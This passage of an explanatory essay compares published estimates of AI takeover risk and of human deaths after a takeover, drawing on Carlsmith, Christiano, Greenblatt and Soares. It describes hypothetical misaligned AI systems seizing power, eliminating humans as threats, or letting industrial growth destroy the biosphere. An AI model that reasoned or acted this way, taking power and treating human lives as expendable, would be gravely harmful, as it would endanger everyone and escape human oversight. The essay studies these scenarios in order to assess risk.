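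The forecasters also estimated that, if artificial general intelligence exists by 2070, there is a 6% chance that by 2200 a loss of control over it will have either wiped out humanity or drastically curtailed humanity's potential. The question combined the two outcomes, so they gave no separate estimate of the risk to people's lives.

Carlsmith lowered his own estimates a little in response. The forecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions about the distant future, where their record is less proven. He was even less inclined to defer to them on the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, because he regards it as largely a question of ethics.

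That seems right about part of the premise. People who are good at predicting elections have no special authority on whether a world of contented AI systems would make up for what humans had lost. But the premise also includes a prediction about which goals the winning systems would have, as the argument with Aschenbrenner shows. Forecasting skill might help a little with that, although nobody has been able to check their predictions about AI takeovers and learn from their mistakes.

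Superforecasters have since underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which is a reason to trust them less about when powerful systems will arrive. This has little bearing on the catastrophe premise, because someone can badly misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right about how much would be lost if AI systems ran the world.

### The effect on the total

Carlsmith's probabilities for his first five premises multiply to about 5.4%. His total would be 2.2% with the superforecasters' 40% for the catastrophe premise, 2.7% with Aschenbrenner's 50%, and 5.3% with the 98% given by the most pessimistic reviewers. The nine reviewers' answers to this question change the result by a factor of about two at most.

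The disempowerment premise makes far more difference. If Carlsmith had used Thorstad's 0.5% for it and kept his other numbers, his estimate would have been 0.06%. With Kokotajlo's 95%, it would have been 12%, which is 190 times as much.

Garfinkel's doubts about the catastrophe premise also lowered his estimate only slightly. His six numbers multiply to 0.4%, and if he had given that premise Carlsmith's 95%, the total would have been 0.5%. In a comment under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* he wrote that he was a little surprised by how small his total was, since he would have guessed a couple of percent. He thought that splitting the argument into so many steps might have biased the result downwards.

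## How likely people are to die after an AI takeover

Carlsmith's report leaves open how likely people are to die if AI systems take power. In his Austin talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, he said that extinction isn't "the central thing we need to focus on". He was explaining what his argument needs, not claiming that people would probably live. In the same talk, he described the frightening situation as one with AI systems that "could take over the world and kill everyone". Neither remark gives a probability of death, but other people have tried to estimate one.

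### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a widely used method of training AI models with human feedback, published a list of rough probabilities in 2023. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome was, and he thought they were confusing dying with having a bad future.

He gave a 22% probability to an AI takeover. He gave a 20% probability to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeovers accounted for 11 points of that 20%, and things like more destructive wars or terrorism accounted for the other 9. He gave a 46% probability to humanity irreversibly messing up its future within the same ten years. That is the closest of his estimates to Carlsmith's existential catastrophe, though it includes disasters unrelated to misaligned AI.

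Christiano gave a 22% chance that AI takes over and an 11% chance that it takes over and most people die, which implies even odds that most people die if AI takes over. By "most" he meant more than half, and he said his estimate of the average share of people killed was about the same. His actual figure might be a little higher, because the 11% leaves out deaths more than ten years later. He told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

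Christiano discussed the subject again in a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as saying there is a high risk of takeover within three years, and roughly even odds if development goes as fast as possible. Christiano thought it "reasonably likely many people would die" during the transition, or soon afterwards if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable. Even if nobody died, he said, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

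Some of the coverage went further than Christiano did. Wells's subheading attributes to him the claim that AI will probably kill most of us, which is stronger than anything in the passages Wells quotes. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) leads with Christiano's remark that an AI accident is the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That could be true at a probability well under 50%, since even heart disease, the world's leading cause of death, accounts for far fewer than half of all deaths. A 50% chance of a takeover that killed half of humanity would give each person a 25% chance of dying from it, which is probably enough to make the remark true.

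Two of his other figures are easy to misread as estimates of the chance of death. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, quotes him giving a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI would disrupt people's normal lives within a year, but that figure covers enslavement and collateral damage as well as death. In an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of takeover over the next year nearer to 10% than 1%.

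### Greenblatt's estimate

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gave a more detailed answer in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AI systems take over, about 50% of the people then alive will die in expectation, and there is about a 25% chance that everyone will. The 50% is an average over very different outcomes, including some in which almost nobody dies.

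Greenblatt defines a takeover as misaligned systems seizing effectively all power, excluding cases where they get it by trading with humans and mostly keeping their side of the deals. Carlsmith's disempowerment can come about largely through commerce, so it includes some gentler cases that Greenblatt leaves out. Greenblatt's "death" is broader than the ordinary word. It includes an AI rewiring people's brains so that they approve of it, or scanning people into computers against their will, unless they would be fine with this on reflection. He uses "extinction" to mean that the takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years.

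### What an indifferent AI would do

The best-known case for expecting everyone to die comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works with the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The two put their conclusion in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They also contributed to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues 2025), a shorter online introduction that describes human extinction as "the expected outcome" if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods.

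In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that an AI with no feelings about humans either way would still have reasons to kill them after taking over. It could burn plants and animals for energy to speed up its own growth. It could also surround the sun with equipment to collect its light, which would freeze Earth. An AI that could do both would have no reason to do only one. People who had just built one superintelligence might also build another, which could be a real rival, and Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them forever to prevent this.

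An obvious objection is that humans haven't killed all the cows. Soares replies that we don't yet know how to turn a cow's atoms into something we'd like better. The number of horses fell dramatically once people had cars, and he says the remaining horses exist because some people enjoy having them around.

Greenblatt accepts most of this. He agrees that everyone would die if AI systems had all the power and no motive to keep humans alive, most likely because rapid industrial growth would boil the oceans or dismantle the biosphere. Christiano, in a comment on Soares's post, also thinks severe climate damage is a more plausible cause of death than a blocked-out sun. They dispute whether the systems would be that indifferent.

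### The price of sparing people

Christiano complained that Soares hadn't asked how much an AI would gain by killing people. He guessed that the gain would be between a trillionth and a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually get. Keeping Earth livable might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. Another commenter answered the point about rivals by saying that giving every human several superintelligent guards would take few resources compared with feeding that human.

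If keeping people alive takes such a small share of an AI's resources, a very weak preference might be enough to save them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people spend far more than that on the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought an AI's preferences would probably be messy too, and saw many ways the AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that made it.

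Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit about humans, and to go on caring once it is vastly more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care about something a bit like humans. But he expects it to build an improved imitation and get rid of the originals, which he doesn't count as survival. People who wanted to preserve nature might similarly redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals.

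Another objection, from a reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, is that an AI that slightly preferred a world with humans might still prefer an extra galaxy, and a billionth of the reachable universe could be a whole galaxy. Similarly, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources however rich one is. Most people, for example, wouldn't kill everyone on Earth, or a planet of aliens, to get one more galaxy.

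The reply shows that such minds are possible, since humans have them, but not that training would produce one. The reader also thought the reply a poor fit for AI systems that learn by pursuing reward. Greenblatt himself lists ways slight caring could fail. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, several AI systems might be racing each other for resources, or the AI might never get around to saving people, as human organizations rarely act on very small priorities.

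He estimates about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough. That makes roughly a 70% chance that people survive the industrial growth for this reason. The odds improve slightly if the AI has stronger motives or doesn't want to expand quickly. His final estimate is a 15% chance that the growth kills everyone.

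Greenblatt's 70% depends heavily on the 85%. A commenter on Redwood Research's post put the same figure at no more than 10% or 15%, arguing that humans who had managed to make an AI care about them for their own sake would probably also have prevented the takeover. Using that estimate in Greenblatt's calculation lowers the 70% to about 10%.

### Would anyone pay to keep humans alive?

The AI might spare us partly because aliens it could one day meet would reward it for doing so. Greenblatt also takes seriously acausal trade, a bargain between parties who never communicate, in which each does its part because it predicts that the other will. For example, humans who had solved alignment in another branch of the universe might give their own AI's rivals something in return for sparing us here.

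But buyers might not want what we would want. Another commenter argued that some buyers would prefer humans frozen in their present state, or stored as data, and that an AI unsure who its customers were would keep people in whatever form it could sell most widely. Greenblatt thought keeping people physically alive would take few extra resources, and that buyers who cared about humans would mostly want to respect their wishes. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would sell our recorded brain states to aliens, but says this isn't what people have in mind when they ask why it wouldn't just leave us alone.

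In a later comment, Greenblatt gave only about a 35% chance that AI systems would care enough by themselves to spend more than one ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would provide the incentive, if the systems care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for some other outcome. A good part of his optimism therefore seems to depend on trade, which is much harder to reason about than whether the systems care by themselves. He had also become more pessimistic, giving about a 35% chance that industrial growth kills more than half of humanity and about a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction.

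### Killing on the way to power

Even if sparing humans would take few resources, that protects them less while they can still fight back, which is also when the AI in Carlsmith's footnote 160 has the most reason to harm them. Greenblatt and Christiano both expect weaker AI systems to be more dangerous in this respect. A very powerful system could make itself safe from humans with almost no effort, but one only slightly ahead might need to threaten or kill people.

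One commenter thought the most plausible route to extinction, by far, was an AI killing people to remove threats to itself. An AI a little smarter than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and competing AI systems, and once it had enough robots to run things without us, an engineered virus would remove them all. Greenblatt replied that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Mass killing provokes a stronger response, and an AI that is slowly gaining control may do better by keeping its human allies until it no longer needs them, when killing them would gain it little.

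The comparison with coups is limited. Several readers pointed out that people who seize a government usually want a population to rule and other countries to trade with, and an AI might want neither. But Greenblatt's point about provoking a response applies to any system that isn't yet sure of winning, whether or not the comparison holds.

Christiano thinks the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover is a war between AI systems. Growing a few days faster hardly matters to AI systems as a whole, but it could decide which of two rivals gets most of the resources, so each would risk losing out if it slowed down to spare humans. Soares doesn't expect long fights of this kind, because he thinks a single AI could quickly get far enough ahead to end them.

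If industrial growth doesn't kill everyone, Greenblatt expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. He adds a 4% chance that everyone dies because an AI actively wants to kill humans or do something as bad to them. Together with the 15% from industrial growth, that is roughly his 25% for extinction. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which brings the average to about half:

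0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

### What this does to Carlsmith's figures

In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 5.4% chance of disempowerment by 2070 and a 5.1% chance of existential catastrophe. The percentages in the first column below are assumptions chosen to cover most of the range of opinion, and none comes from Carlsmith.

| Assumed share of disempowerment cases in which everyone dies | Resulting risk of extinction | Carlsmith's risk of catastrophe |
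|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 5.1% |

The last column stays the same because Carlsmith's 95% for the catastrophe premise already averages over cases with and without survivors. That 95% does limit what he could consistently believe about the cases with survivors. If every extinction is a catastrophe and 25% of cases end in extinction, about 93% of the cases with survivors must be catastrophes too. If 90% end in extinction, only half of the cases with survivors need to be.

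Any one person's risk of being killed is higher than the risk of extinction, because a takeover could kill many people without killing everyone. Using Greenblatt's 50% average, and ignoring the differences between what he means by takeover and what Carlsmith means by disempowerment, someone alive at the time would have a 2.7% chance of being killed, about twice the 1.4% chance of extinction.

Greenblatt, Christiano and Soares all say that how likely people are to die makes little difference to their own priorities, because losing the long-term future would be terrible anyway. A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if the evidence doesn't support near-certain death, announcing it is like a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target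 will soon kill everyone.

Soares rejected the charge that he was misleading people. He said he could not rule out a small future for humanity in an alien zoo or on a spare asteroid turned into a computer, but in every plausible version he could see, people first went through something he would call death. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones. Even if he is right about that, they would still want to know their chances of being killed. His confidence on that question depends on an argument about AI indifference that his post deliberately leaves out.
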